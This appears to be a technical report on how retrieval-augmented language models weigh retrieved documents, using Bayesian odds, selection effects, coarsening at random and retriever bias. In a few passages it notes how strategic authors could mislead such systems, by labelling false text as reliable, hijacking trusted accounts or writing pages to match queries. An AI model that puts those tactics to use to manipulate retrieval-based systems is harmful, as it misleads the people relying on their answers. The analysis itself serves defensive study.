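# Selection effects and strategic sources when language models weigh retrieved documents

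## What does it mean to weigh a retrieved document by its reliability?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question by first searching a collection of documents and then writing its answer from the results. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, credit the term to Lewis and colleagues and call RAG the default way to adapt a model to knowledge that its training left out, such as a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news. Some documents are wrong or out of date, and others come from people who gain if the reader believes them, so the model has to determine how far each one should change its answer.

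The usual solution is to trust a document as much as one trusts its source. Stating this idea in terms of probability makes it precise and shows what must be true of the documents for it to work.

### From query to answer

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the whole collection of documents, called the corpus, into passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. When a query arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too. A component called the retriever then computes a similarity score between the query and each passage, often the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and passes on the k passages with the highest scores, called the top-k. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) describes this step as the main decision point in a RAG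 system, which seems right, since the language model never receives the rest of the corpus. The system then pastes the top-k passages into the prompt beside the question, and the language model writes its answer.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, compress all this into one line. With a query q, a corpus D, a retriever R and a language model G, the answer is

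answer = G(q, R(q, D)).

The expression has no term for who wrote a document or how often that author is right.

Working systems vary this basic design, and each variation changes which passages the model reads. Some retrievers match exact words instead of vectors, and many combine both methods. A reranker, a second and slower scoring model, may reorder the candidates before the top few go into the prompt. Other systems rewrite the query first, or have the model draft a hypothetical answer and search for passages that resemble the draft. In what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

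Suppose someone asks whether an herbal supplement lowers blood pressure, and k is 5. The corpus may hold thousands of pages on the subject, but the model reads only five passages, all of which report that the supplement works. How confident should the model be that it does?

### Odds, and a source that is right four times in five

Odds express a probability as a ratio. A claim with a probability of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1, because it is four times as likely to be true as false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out how odds should change in the light of evidence, a rule equivalent to Bayes' theorem:

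odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a positive medical test, it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. An observation that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's confidence in the claim, however striking it looks.

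Applying the rule to documents requires a model of a source. The simplest model gives each source a fixed probability r of being right, whichever answer is correct. Such a source says yes with probability r if the supplement works and with probability 1 − r if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of a yes is therefore r/(1 − r), which is 4 when r = 0.8. A reader who starts at even odds and reads one document that says yes ends at odds of 4 to 1 that the supplement works.

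When the errors of several documents are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Five agreeing documents, each from a source with r = 0.8, have a joint likelihood ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024. A reader who began at even odds then gives the claim a probability above 0.999. Even a sceptic who started at 1 to 100 against the supplement ends at about 10 to 1 in favour, or 91 percent. Opposing documents cancel out, so three such documents for the claim and two against leave a ratio of 4, the same as one favourable document.

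This model is a good deal older than RAG. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, used it for the labels that paid online workers attach to images, where some workers are careful and others click at random. The model is a simple case of one that Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979. If the possible answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule is a weighted vote in which a worker with accuracy r gets the weight

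ln[(L − 1)r / (1 − r)],

where L is the number of possible answers. With two answers this is the logarithm of r/(1 − r), or about 1.39 for r = 0.8. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying ratios, so the weighted vote is Bayes' rule in another dress. A coin-flipper gets a weight of zero, and a worker who is usually wrong gets a negative one. With more possible answers an accurate worker counts for more: at r = 0.8 and five answers the ratio rises from 4 to 16. The reason is that the model spreads mistakes evenly over the wrong answers, so that two mistaken workers seldom agree. (A group that has settled on one false answer behaves quite differently.)

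The reliability r has to be the same whichever answer is correct. If a shop's website calls every supplement effective, and 80 percent of the supplements on the market are, the site is right 80 percent of the time. But it would call a supplement effective whether or not it was, so its claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence. Dawid and Skene's full model can represent such a source because it has a separate accuracy for each true answer. The proposals below use a single reliability score per source or type of source, which cannot represent it.

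### Reliability weights in proposed systems

Ordinary RAG has no explicit weights. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, point out that pasting passages into a prompt amounts to assuming that they are reliable, consistent with one another and equally useful. Several groups have tried to do better with reliability weighting, which weights each document by how often its source is right. This method doesn't model how the document came to be among those the reader sees.

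The simplest version is a reranker from July 2026, described in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It scores a document by multiplying its similarity to the query by a fixed number for its type of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) chose the numbers by hand, as assumptions about credibility in health information. They don't claim that the numbers are the best ones or present them as probabilities of being right. For comparison, the last column below treats them as probabilities and shows the likelihood ratio that each would imply on a two-answer question.

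| Type of source | Prior | Implied likelihood ratio if r equals the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 | 19 |
| Government | 0.90 | 9 |
| Established news | 0.75 | 3 |
| Organization report | 0.70 | 2.3 |
| Blog | 0.50 | 1 |
| User-generated | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Unknown | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Multiplying similarity by the prior is a much weaker correction than multiplying odds. A blog post still outranks a peer-reviewed article if it is more than 1.9 times as similar to the query, whereas under the source model a blog with r = 0.5 would provide no evidence however well it matched. The prior also affects only the ranking. Once a blog post reaches the top five, the model reads it in the same prompt as the peer-reviewed article, and the prior no longer reduces its weight.

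Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the reranker on 120 health documents and ten queries. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72, but they judged relevance by topic alone, so this figure does not measure whether the answers would have been truer. Ten of the documents contained misleading or false medical claims and were written to match the queries closely. Their share of the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and it rose for two of the ten queries, apparently because the reweighting also pushed down harmless documents of low standing. The test was also easy because the false documents were honestly labeled "AI-generated" or "user-generated".

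Fixed priors for whole categories are crude, so Hwang and colleagues estimate a score for each source. Their method puts a set of test questions to every source separately. It starts with equal weights, takes a weighted vote on each question, measures how often each source agreed with the winning answer, converts that rate into a new weight, and repeats until the weights settle. The weight is N·w − 1, where N is the number of sources and w is the estimated reliability. This formula adapts Li and Yu's linear approximation to the logarithm above. They preferred the approximation in practice because the logarithm diverges as an estimate approaches 0 or 1.

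One of their examples shows the method at its best. The question was when the eighth season of a television series would return. Two of six sources gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three gave no answer. A simple majority vote picks 2018, which is wrong. The two sources for 2018 had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, while the source for 2017 had 0.89. The formula therefore picks 2017, with a score of 4.34 against 1.48 for 2018.

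Hwang and colleagues also tested their method on real speakers. It estimated one politician's reliability at 0.175, close to the 0.165 they took as the true value, which was the share of true statements among 388 that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had examined. But PolitiFact examines statements that seem to need checking, so the politician's remarks at large may well be true far more often. In that case, 0.165 would be the wrong r for a remark that reached the reader by some other route.

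Reliability can also come from experience. Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, give every source the same starting score and adjust it after each answer. The system first estimates how much each retrieved document contributed to the answer. If the user reports that the answer was correct, it adds that amount to the score of the document's source, and if not it subtracts it. (When the answer did not draw on the documents, the score stays put.) The reranker then blends two numbers,

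final score = (1 − α) × reranking score + α × rescaled reliability,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the source's record counts.

In the main experiment, six simulated sources held the same Wikipedia documents, with between none and all of the answer-bearing words replaced by random ones. A small Llama model answered 30.6 percent of questions correctly when the system ignored reliability, 42.7 percent after the system had learned reliability scores from 500 queries, and 44.2 percent when all the sources were clean. When each source held different documents, learning the scores raised accuracy only from 28.7 to 30.6 percent, because the most reliable source often lacked the relevant page. The learned scores also depend on users telling correct answers from wrong ones, which people often cannot do when they are asking about something they don't know. A convincing false answer would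 raise the score of the source that supplied it.

Some systems use Bayesian or evidential methods without weighing sources in this way. Hossain and colleagues have a second model rate how strongly each retrieved passage supports each candidate answer, then combine the ratings so that disagreement lowers confidence. The model bases each rating on the passage's text, with no record of its source. *BayesRAG* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that a combination of text and image is the best match for a query, not the probability that a claim in it is true.

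### Three assumptions behind the 1,024

All the arithmetic above starts from the documents the reader already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* cautions that how evidence bears on a hypothesis depends on the conditions under which the observations were made, and it includes those conditions in the likelihood. For five passages in a prompt, the conditions include the search that found them and their authors' reasons for writing. The figure of 1,024 is correct under three assumptions about these conditions.

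Weighing documents by their reliability assumes that what they say didn't affect whether they reached the reader. Li and Yu's model makes the same assumption about workers labelling images. Each worker labels each image with some probability, which can vary by worker and image but doesn't depend on the label the worker gives. That is reasonable for images handed out to a crowd, but a retriever chooses passages by scoring their words, which also contain the answer. If pages that say yes match the query better than pages that say no, the retriever may return five favourable passages whether or not the supplement works.

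The ratios can be multiplied only if the documents' errors are independent given the true answer, so that an error in one document does not make an error in another more likely. Five pages that repeat one press release fail this condition, so together they are worth a single factor of 4.

Treating reliability r as fixed assumes that authors do not change what they write in response to the rule that weighs them. Hwang and colleagues simulate sources that each tell the truth with a set probability, as low as 0.1 for the hostile ones, and Lu and colleagues add random noise to theirs. None of these sources tries to build up a good score and then use it to mislead. Hwang and colleagues mention that a reliable account could start to spread falsehoods after a hacker takes it over, but they consider this uncommon. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon concede that an adversary who knew their priors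 could label misleading text as highly reliable and escape the penalty altogether. An author with something to sell has a reason to do this, and also to write pages that match likely queries.

This report focuses on the assumptions about the draw and the fixed r. When they fail, independence fails too, because a search that favours one answer, or an author who publishes the same claim on many pages, pushes all five documents in the same direction.

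## When can a reader ignore how the evidence was chosen?

The figure of 1,024 for five favourable passages holds only if the passages' content did not influence whether the reader saw them. Statisticians and philosophers studied that condition long before RAG systems existed, mostly using coins, dice and game shows, where one can calculate exactly how much the choice of evidence matters.

When somebody tells us a proposition, we learn both the proposition and that they told us this one out of all those they might have told us. *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* calls it a standard error to forget the second part, and credits Shafer with spelling this out in 1985. The idea is part of what philosophers call the requirement of total evidence, the principle that a reasoner should update on everything it knows, which often includes how someone collected the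 evidence. Kotzen, in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, notes that most philosophers accept some version of the requirement but disagree about how to apply it. The disagreement is sharpest over questions such as why the universe permits life. Problems about coins are easier because we can write down the selection rule.

### Three heads out of ten

Suppose a coin is biased two to one, either towards heads or towards tails, and both are equally likely at the outset. Someone who never lies flips it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, argues that the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the reporter chose which flips to mention.

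A head is twice as likely with the heads coin as with the tails coin, so each head has a likelihood ratio of 2 and each tail has a ratio of 1/2. Davis (2019) works through two cases in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*. If the reporter always names flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they show, the three heads give odds of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1 for the heads coin. If the reporter names every head and nothing else, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 1 to 16. The table gives the odds for two more reporting rules, calculated the same way.

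| How the reporter chooses | What the listener learns | Odds for the heads coin | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they show | Three heads | 8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| Names three heads at random, if there are that many | At least three heads in ten flips | 1.4 to 1 | 0.59 |
| Names the first three heads | Three heads and six tails | 1 to 8 | 0.11 |
| Names every head | Three heads and seven tails | 1 to 16 | 0.06 |

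The reporter says the same true sentence in every row. Naming three heads at random looks most like a search for favourable passages, and it gives the listener almost no evidence. Even the tails coin lands heads at least three times in ten flips about 70 percent of the time, so a reporter who wants to show three heads can usually find them.

One formula covers all four rows:

odds after = odds before × content ratio × selection ratio.

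The content ratio is the likelihood ratio used so far. The selection ratio is the probability that the rule picks exactly these items, given their content, if the claim is true, divided by the same probability if it is false. For the reporter who names every head, the content ratio is 8. The rule picks exactly flips 4, 6 and 9 only if the other seven are tails, which is 128 times less probable with the heads coin. The selection ratio is therefore 1/128, and the product of the two ratios is 1/16.

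When the selection ratio is 1, it has no effect and the selection is ignorable, meaning the reader can treat the evidence as if nobody had selected it. A selection-naive reader always leaves the ratio out, whatever its value.

Someone who watched all ten flips doesn't need the ratio either. The reporter's choice of which three to report adds no information, because that person already saw the other seven. Selection causes trouble when there is evidence the reader never sees, such as the rest of the corpus.

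### The host's protocol

In the Monty Hall problem, a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3, reveals a goat and offers the contestant door 2 instead. Having two doors left doesn't mean that each has a probability of 1/2, though it is tempting to think so and conclude that switching makes no difference.

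Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, call this conditioning in the naive space. The naive space contains only the three possible positions of the car, and the contestant crosses one off. Their "sophisticated" space pairs each position with what the host does, according to his protocol. If he must open one of the other doors and must reveal a goat, he has a choice only when the car is behind door 1. Let q be the probability that he then opens door 3. There are four possible combinations:

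| Car | Host opens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 | (1 − q)/3 |
| Door 1 | Door 3 | q/3 |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | 1/3 |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | 1/3 |

Once he opens door 3, only the two middle rows remain, and the probability that the car is behind door 1 is q/(1 + q). If he picks at random when he has a choice, q is 1/2, the probability is 1/3, and switching wins two times in three. Door 3 is certain to hide a goat under either remaining position of the car, so the content ratio in the formula is 1 and all the information comes from the selection ratio.

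No value of q makes the naive answer of 1/2 correct whichever door the host opens. If q = 1, the host opens door 3 whenever he can, and the answer is correct when he does. But this host opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so in that case the contestant's door has no chance of hiding the car.

The answer changes if the host follows a different rule. If he opens door 3 without regard to what is behind it and reveals a goat, the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize. If he offers a switch only to contestants who have already picked the winning door, they should decline. Yudkowsky uses these variants to show that the contestant has to condition on the host's decision to open the door as well as on what is behind it.

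The naive answer also fails a quick check that follows from the account of reliable prediction in *Safe Probability* (Grünwald, 2016). The probabilities a reasoner might hold after seeing the evidence have to average out to the one it held before. The contestant starts with a probability of 1/3 for door 1, but the naive method raises this to 1/2 whichever door the host opens, so the average is also 1/2. The same check applies to search results. If a reader expects a search to return five favourable passages whether or not the supplement lowers blood pressure, those passages shouldn't raise its confidence when they arrive.

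### Coarsening at random

Statisticians have an exact condition for when the naive method is safe. *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) introduces it with a fair die. Suppose I throw the die, look at it, and tell you truthfully that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4}. Most people who have studied probability would say the chance of a 3 is now 1/4.

Suppose, though, that my only other possible statement was {3, 4, 5, 6}, and that I toss a coin to choose between the two when the result fits both. In 6,000 throws of the die, I expect 1,000 of each number. I will announce {1, 2, 3, 4} after every 1 and 2, but after only half of the 3s and half of the 4s, which makes 3,000 announcements. Of these, 1,000 follow a 1 and 500 follow a 3, so given this announcement, the chance of a 1 is 1/3 and the chance of a 3 is 1/6.

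A message like this is a coarsening of the result, since it gives a set where the speaker knows the exact number. Heitjan and Rubin showed in 1991 that naive conditioning is correct exactly when the speaker's rule satisfies a condition they named coarsening at random, or CAR. For each set U that the speaker might announce,

P(announce U | w) = P(announce U | w′) for all possibilities w and w′ in U.

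Under coarsening at random (CAR), the probability of being shown a set U is the same whichever possibility in U is true. The reader then learns only that the truth lies in U. *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (2011) describes CAR as the assumption needed to ignore the difference between "U is observed" and "U has occurred".

No way of choosing between the two announcements about the die satisfies it. After a 1, I have to say {1, 2, 3, 4}, so CAR requires me to say it after every 3 as well. But after a 5, I have to say {3, 4, 5, 6}, so I would have to say that after every 3 too. Van Ommen and colleagues stress that there is nothing wrong with conditioning itself. The mistake is to condition in a space too small to represent how the speaker chooses. (They go on to develop a cautious rule for readers who don't know how the speaker chooses.)

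Grünwald and Halpern conclude that CAR holds "rather infrequently". If the possible observations never overlap, it always holds, because each state of the world permits only one observation and the speaker has nothing to choose. For example, the host who opens door 3 regardless will reveal either that the car is behind door 3 or that it is behind one of the other two. With two overlapping observations, as in the die and the standard Monty Hall problem, CAR fails unless the overlap has a probability of 0 or 1. With three overlapping observations, CAR can hold in a few special patterns, such as when exactly two of the three are true in every state of the world and the speaker picks either of them with equal probability.

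Statisticians nevertheless use CAR all the time, because some common problems have the right structure. Grünwald and Halpern describe a drug trial that measures patients' blood pressure before and after treatment, but some patients drop out. If the drug would have had the same effect on the dropouts as on those who stayed, the researchers can estimate its effect from those who stayed. But if patients leave because the drug isn't working, the remaining patients make it look better than it is. In one real trial, physicians judged that the drug's effect on the dropouts was very different from its effect on the other patients.

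Grünwald and Halpern also describe a procedure that guarantees CAR, and this result is more useful for thinking about search. In the simple version, there is a set of sensors, each of which divides the possible states of the world into non-overlapping sets, with one reading for each set. An experimenter picks a sensor without regard to the state of the world and reports its reading. In the extended version, the experimenter may look at a reading, discard it and try again, as long as the overall chance of a discard is the same in every state of the world. They prove that this extended procedure can produce every case of CAR and nothing else.

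### The clever arguer

Coin reporters and game-show hosts follow fixed rules, but Yudkowsky's essay is mainly about a speaker with a motive, whom he calls the clever arguer. The arguer's job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. He isn't allowed to lie, but he can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds are more likely to have. A listener who gives each such sign its full weight can end up believing anything if the arguer has enough signs to choose from.

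The stamp is still evidence, so the listener shouldn't ignore the arguer altogether. Yudkowsky's solution, as with the coin, is for the listener to ask in which possible worlds a speaker who chooses his words this way would have said these things.

Yudkowsky wrote that a listener's probability should start at 1/2, rise with each point the arguer makes, and fall sharply when the arguer stops, because stopping rules out any further points. He was replying to a commenter on the essay who had suggested starting from a low probability and letting it climb with each point. In the coin example, suppose the arguer is reading out every head, in random order, and the listener knows this. After three heads, with perhaps more to come, the probability of the heads coin is 0.59, and it falls to 0.06 if the arguer stops there. After five heads, stopping lowers it from 0.81 to 0.50. After seven, stopping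 lowers it only from 0.97 to 0.94.

Another commenter, who signed as "g", gave a useful benchmark. The listener should consider how good a case this arguer could make if the evidence were evenly balanced. A case of exactly that strength should leave the probability at 1/2, a better one should raise it and a worse one should lower it. For the coin the benchmark is five heads, so three heads count against the coin that the arguer is promoting. (If the arguer can foresee how listeners will discount him, the problem becomes a game between the two sides.)

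When a search always returns five passages, like an arguer with time for only five points, the reader can't tell whether there were more to find. In a large corpus, the search could probably have found five passages for either side, so the benchmark for judging them is correspondingly high.

Davis uses the coin example to argue that a listener who knows the reporting rule can correct for it, even if the rule is very one-sided. Errors come from a mistaken belief about the rule, which can turn a probability of 0.06 into 0.89 even if every report is true. The potential error grows with the amount of evidence available. A coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time will still give about 100 tails in 10,000 flips. Suppose a listener is deciding between this coin and one that lands tails 99 percent of the time, and thinks the reports are unselected. Hearing about just three of those tails would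 favour the wrong coin by almost a million to one.

Comparing several reporters helps if only one of them is selective, because her reports will differ from the others'. Davis points out that this fails when their environment leads them all to select in the same direction, even if each is trying to be honest. Passages in a prompt can have this problem even when their authors are unconnected, because the same retriever selected them all. As a partial remedy, Davis suggests that reporters disclose how they filter, since open cherry-picking does much less harm than hidden cherry-picking.

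Yudkowsky also warns against the opposite error of dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. Someone who knows a debate well usually knows the best points on both sides, so a one-sided argument gives them no reason to suspect hidden evidence. Discounting such an argument makes sense mainly for someone who hears one side of an unfamiliar question, and a model that has just run a search is often in that position.

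### What ignorable selection would require of a search system

In the supplement example, a state of the world must include both whether the supplement works and what every page in the corpus says. By reading five passages, the model learns that the corpus contains those five, which is true in many states. In each of those states, the corpus also contains many other groups of five that the search might have returned instead. Because the possible observations overlap heavily, the selection isn't guaranteed to be ignorable.

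Grünwald and Halpern's procedure suggests how to design a search that would let a reader ignore how the pages were chosen. Each "sensor" corresponds to a list of pages to read. The system would have to choose the list without regard to what the pages report about the supplement, and then pass on whatever they contain. It could draw five pages at random from all those on the subject, or take five trials from a register that researchers filled in before they had results. It could also throw out pages that never mention blood pressure, provided that the number of such pages doesn't depend on whether the supplement works. It could not throw out pages that report no effect, because there would be more of them if the supplement were useless.

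For a single yes-or-no question, the requirement is slightly weaker than CAR. The chance of selecting these five passages may depend on what they say, because the reader can see that. It may also vary with the rest of the corpus, as long as it is the same on average whether the claim is true or false.

Ranking by similarity doesn't meet this requirement in general, because whether a passage reaches the top five depends on all the other passages. Suppose favourable pages match the query better. If the supplement doesn't work, there are probably fewer favourable pages, and each one has a better chance of reaching the top five. The selection ratio is then below 1, which reduces the 1,024.

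A model can't tell from the search results alone whether it can ignore how they were selected. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any pattern of observations is compatible with coarsening at random (CAR), the condition under which selection can be ignored. Five favourable passages could be a fair sample of a corpus where nearly everyone agrees, or a biased sample of a divided one. Telling which requires examining the retriever or the passages it didn't return.

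In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested eight dense retrievers, which compare vectors, on passages about simple facts. For each fact, they measured how strongly the model predicted the usual answer over an alternative, and they found that this preference affected the ranking in all eight. Passages scored higher when they named the answer the model predicted more strongly, even if they were otherwise identical. The effect persisted when the passage with the favoured answer stated the wrong relation and so didn't answer the query. This is direct evidence that the answer in a passage can influence whether a reader sees it. The test used short factual statements, so the size of the effect on a disputed medical question is unknown, but the mechanism would favour whichever answer was more familiar from training.

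An agent that runs several searches adds another source of selection, because what it has already found affects which documents it opens next. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) notes that the opened documents are therefore not a representative sample of the candidates.

If the selection isn't ignorable, the remaining option is to include the selection rule in the update. The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does part of this. Its language model rates, from 0 to 10, how typical a set of search results would be if a hypothesis were true, and again if it were false, given the query and the earlier evidence. The query matters because five favourable pages are less surprising after a search for "supplement lowers blood pressure" than after a neutral one. But the ratings can reflect the retriever's biases only as far as the model has information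 about them, and the paper cautions that nothing guarantees the likelihoods are correct.

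## What does ranking by match to the query do to a passage's evidential weight?

A passage is usually weaker evidence when a search picked it for its match to the query than when it was drawn at random. How much weaker depends on how strongly the match score responds to the answer the passage gives, and on how many passages the search could choose from. This can happen even when every author writes what they believe and never thinks about search engines.

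### The best of N pages

Let A be the claim that the supplement lowers blood pressure. Suppose that each page on the subject asserts A with probability q1 if A is true and q0 if A is false, and that the pages are independent given whether A is true. Pages that don't assert A may deny it or leave the matter open.

A randomly drawn page that asserts A has a likelihood ratio of q1/q0. With q1 = 0.5 and q0 = 0.01, the ratio is 50, which raises a reader's probability for A from 0.5 to 0.98.

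Now suppose that the search returns a page asserting A whenever at least one of the N pages on the subject does so. The reader may see exactly the same page as before, but it has learned only that the N pages include at least one of this kind. If A is true, the chance that no page asserts it is (1 − q1)^N, and if A is false, the chance is (1 − q0)^N. The likelihood ratio is therefore

[1 − (1 − q1)^N] / [1 − (1 − q0)^N].

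| Pages on the subject (N) | Chance of finding support if A is true | Chance if A is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of A, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.096 | 10.4 | 0.91 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | almost 1 | almost 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With a thousand pages, about ten will assert A even if it is false, so the search is almost certain to find a page supporting A whether or not A is true. The page's author is no less reliable than before, and a selection-naive reader would still give the page a ratio of 50. N counts only the pages on the subject, so an obscure question can be safer than a popular one. With three pages, the ratio is still 29.

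Retrieving more passages does not solve the problem. Five randomly chosen pages that all assert A would have a joint likelihood ratio of 50^5, or more than 300 million. If the search instead returns five such pages whenever five exist, the ratio is about 290 when there are 100 pages on the subject and 1.03 when there are 1,000.

An unsuccessful search is much more informative than a successful one. If a search of ten pages finds none that asserts A, the odds shift against A by a factor of 926. But most systems return the k best matches even when none of them asserts A, so the reader has to notice that the claim is missing.

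If the score depends on topic alone, the ratio stays at 50 however large N is. The top page may still be unusual in other ways. For example, a retriever could favour long pages, and the selection would be ignorable if long pages assert A as often as short ones, both when A is true and when it is false.

Real retrievers fall somewhere between these two cases. Suppose that a page asserting A is w times as likely to come first as another page on the subject. When there are many pages, the likelihood ratio of a top result that asserts A is approximately

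(q1/q0) × (1 − q0 + w·q0) / (1 − q1 + w·q1).

This gives 50 when w is 1, 34 when w is 2, 9.9 when w is 10, and 2.0 when w is 100. A mild preference for one answer therefore removes some of the evidence, and only a very strong one removes nearly all of it.

### Queries that contain the answer

Some retrievers come fairly close to scoring by topic alone. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested how well three embedding models find arguments for or against a given claim. On one set of arguments, 39.7 percent of what the best model returned was on the right topic but took the wrong side. Deleting the words that specified the side hardly changed the similarity scores, and adding a reranker lowered that share only to 38.5 percent.

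After further training on arguments for both sides, the same model's error fell to 2 percent. This helps people who want supporting arguments, but it also moves the system towards the best of N. A search that reliably finds support on request will also find it for false claims, so the support it finds is weaker evidence that a claim is true.

People often search for one side of a question without meaning to. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 768 people what they believed about six topics, including caffeine and nuclear energy, and what they would type into Google to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9 and 34 percent of the search terms leaned toward one side, and the direction of the terms correlated weakly with people's beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). In a second study, people chose a food or drink whose health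 effects they were unsure about. The correlation there was 0.34, although only 8 percent said they had picked a term to confirm what they believed.

To measure the effect of search results, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned search terms, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad", to 1,658 people. On all six topics, people's beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the term they had used, by between 0.29 standard deviations (for crime rates) and 1.39 (for nuclear energy). The wording of the terms apparently didn't cause this, because when another 251 people saw identical results about caffeine under three different search terms, their beliefs didn't differ.

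The participants behaved much like selection-naive readers, since they changed their beliefs in response to the results without accounting for how the query had shaped them. In a related experiment, people who saw results about a food's benefits and people who saw results about its risks rated them as equally useful and relevant, so there was little in the results to show readers that they were one-sided.

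Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, tested leading questions on a RAG system. They rewrote 3,610 questions from a standard test set, many to include a false belief, as in "Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?" With the dense retriever Contriever, a small Qwen model answered 45.8 percent of the original questions correctly and 39.5 percent of the rewritten ones. With BM25, a standard word-matching method, accuracy fell from 32.4 to 28.0 percent.

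Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to passages that echo the false belief, but these figures alone can't establish that. A third of the rewritten questions contained an irrelevant sentence instead of a false belief. The Qwen model was also given the rewritten question, so its answers may have followed the premise even without the passages' influence. Better evidence comes from a reranker that they trained to favour passages from which a model could still answer correctly. The gap between original and rewritten questions was 1.3 points with this reranker and 5.2 with an ordinary one. The answering model was the same in both cases, so the choice of passages can at least make up for much of the loss.

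HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings) searches with a draft answer, so the query contains an answer even when the question is neutral. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), which describes a system for biomedical questions, justifies the method on the grounds that even a partly wrong draft resembles the relevant documents more closely than the question does.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) gives an example of this method both succeeding and failing. A question referred to an unnamed borough connected with a 1918 film, and an ordinary search found nothing about the borough in the top 20 results. One draft correctly named Fort Lee, New Jersey, and led the search to the right passage. Another draft was wrong, and without a reranker, a passage about Brooklyn ranked above the one about Fort Lee.

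In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) investigated how much of the benefit of such drafts comes from what the model learned in training. On a set of scientific claims, drafts by GPT-4o-mini raised the share of the reference evidence found in the top five results from 55.1 to 61.2 percent. The share was 68.4 percent when the draft contained a sentence that followed from the reference evidence, and 50.8 percent when it didn't. The lower figure is worse than the average without drafts. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because claims on which the model learned little may also be harder to search for. But Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern with seven language models and three datasets, with few exceptions. The method seems to help most when the model could have answered without searching.

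One response to leading queries is to search for the opposite claim as well. The fact-checking system in *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) has a language model negate each claim, then searches Wikipedia, PubMed and Google for both versions. The negation doesn't always contradict the original. One of the paper's examples turns "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine" into "A surplus of vitamin B12 decreases homocysteine", but both statements could be true. Even with a proper negation, a large corpus will usually contain pages supporting each side, and the reader won't know how many more there are than the search returned.

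### Retrievers that search for the answer they expect

Avigad and colleagues found that even with a neutral query, rankings lean towards the answer favoured by the retriever's training, though the size of the effect varies widely. They tested each of eight retrievers on 1,000 pairs of passages, such as "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and the same sentence with "Bulgaria" in place of "India".

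The more strongly a retriever expected one answer over the other, the more its scores tended to favour the passage containing that answer. The correlation ranged from 0.21 for DPR, an older retriever, to 0.52 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B. The passage with the expected answer scored higher in 62.5 percent of pairs for DPR and 94.6 percent for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. If the answer had no effect on the scores, the figure would be 50 percent. Even when the passage with the expected answer was about something else, such as where Roy died, it outscored the passage about citizenship in 36.6 to 65.0 percent of pairs, depending on the retriever.

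The sample included only facts for which the model already leaned towards the usual answer, so these aren't rates for ordinary searches. But Avigad and colleagues also tested questions with several correct answers on a natural collection of documents. With every retriever, passages with an answer the model knew tended to rank above those with an equally correct but less familiar one.

As a rough illustration, suppose that the retriever is biased toward pages that say the supplement works, and that these rates apply to real pages. At 62.5 percent, w is about 1.7, and the likelihood ratio of a favourable top result falls from 50 to 38. At 94.6 percent, w is about 17.5 and the ratio falls to 6. The actual loss is probably smaller, because real pages differ in many other ways that affect their scores. If the retriever is instead biased toward pages that say the supplement fails, the effect reverses.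 A favourable page that still ranks first has a ratio of about 94, so it is stronger evidence than a randomly chosen favourable page.

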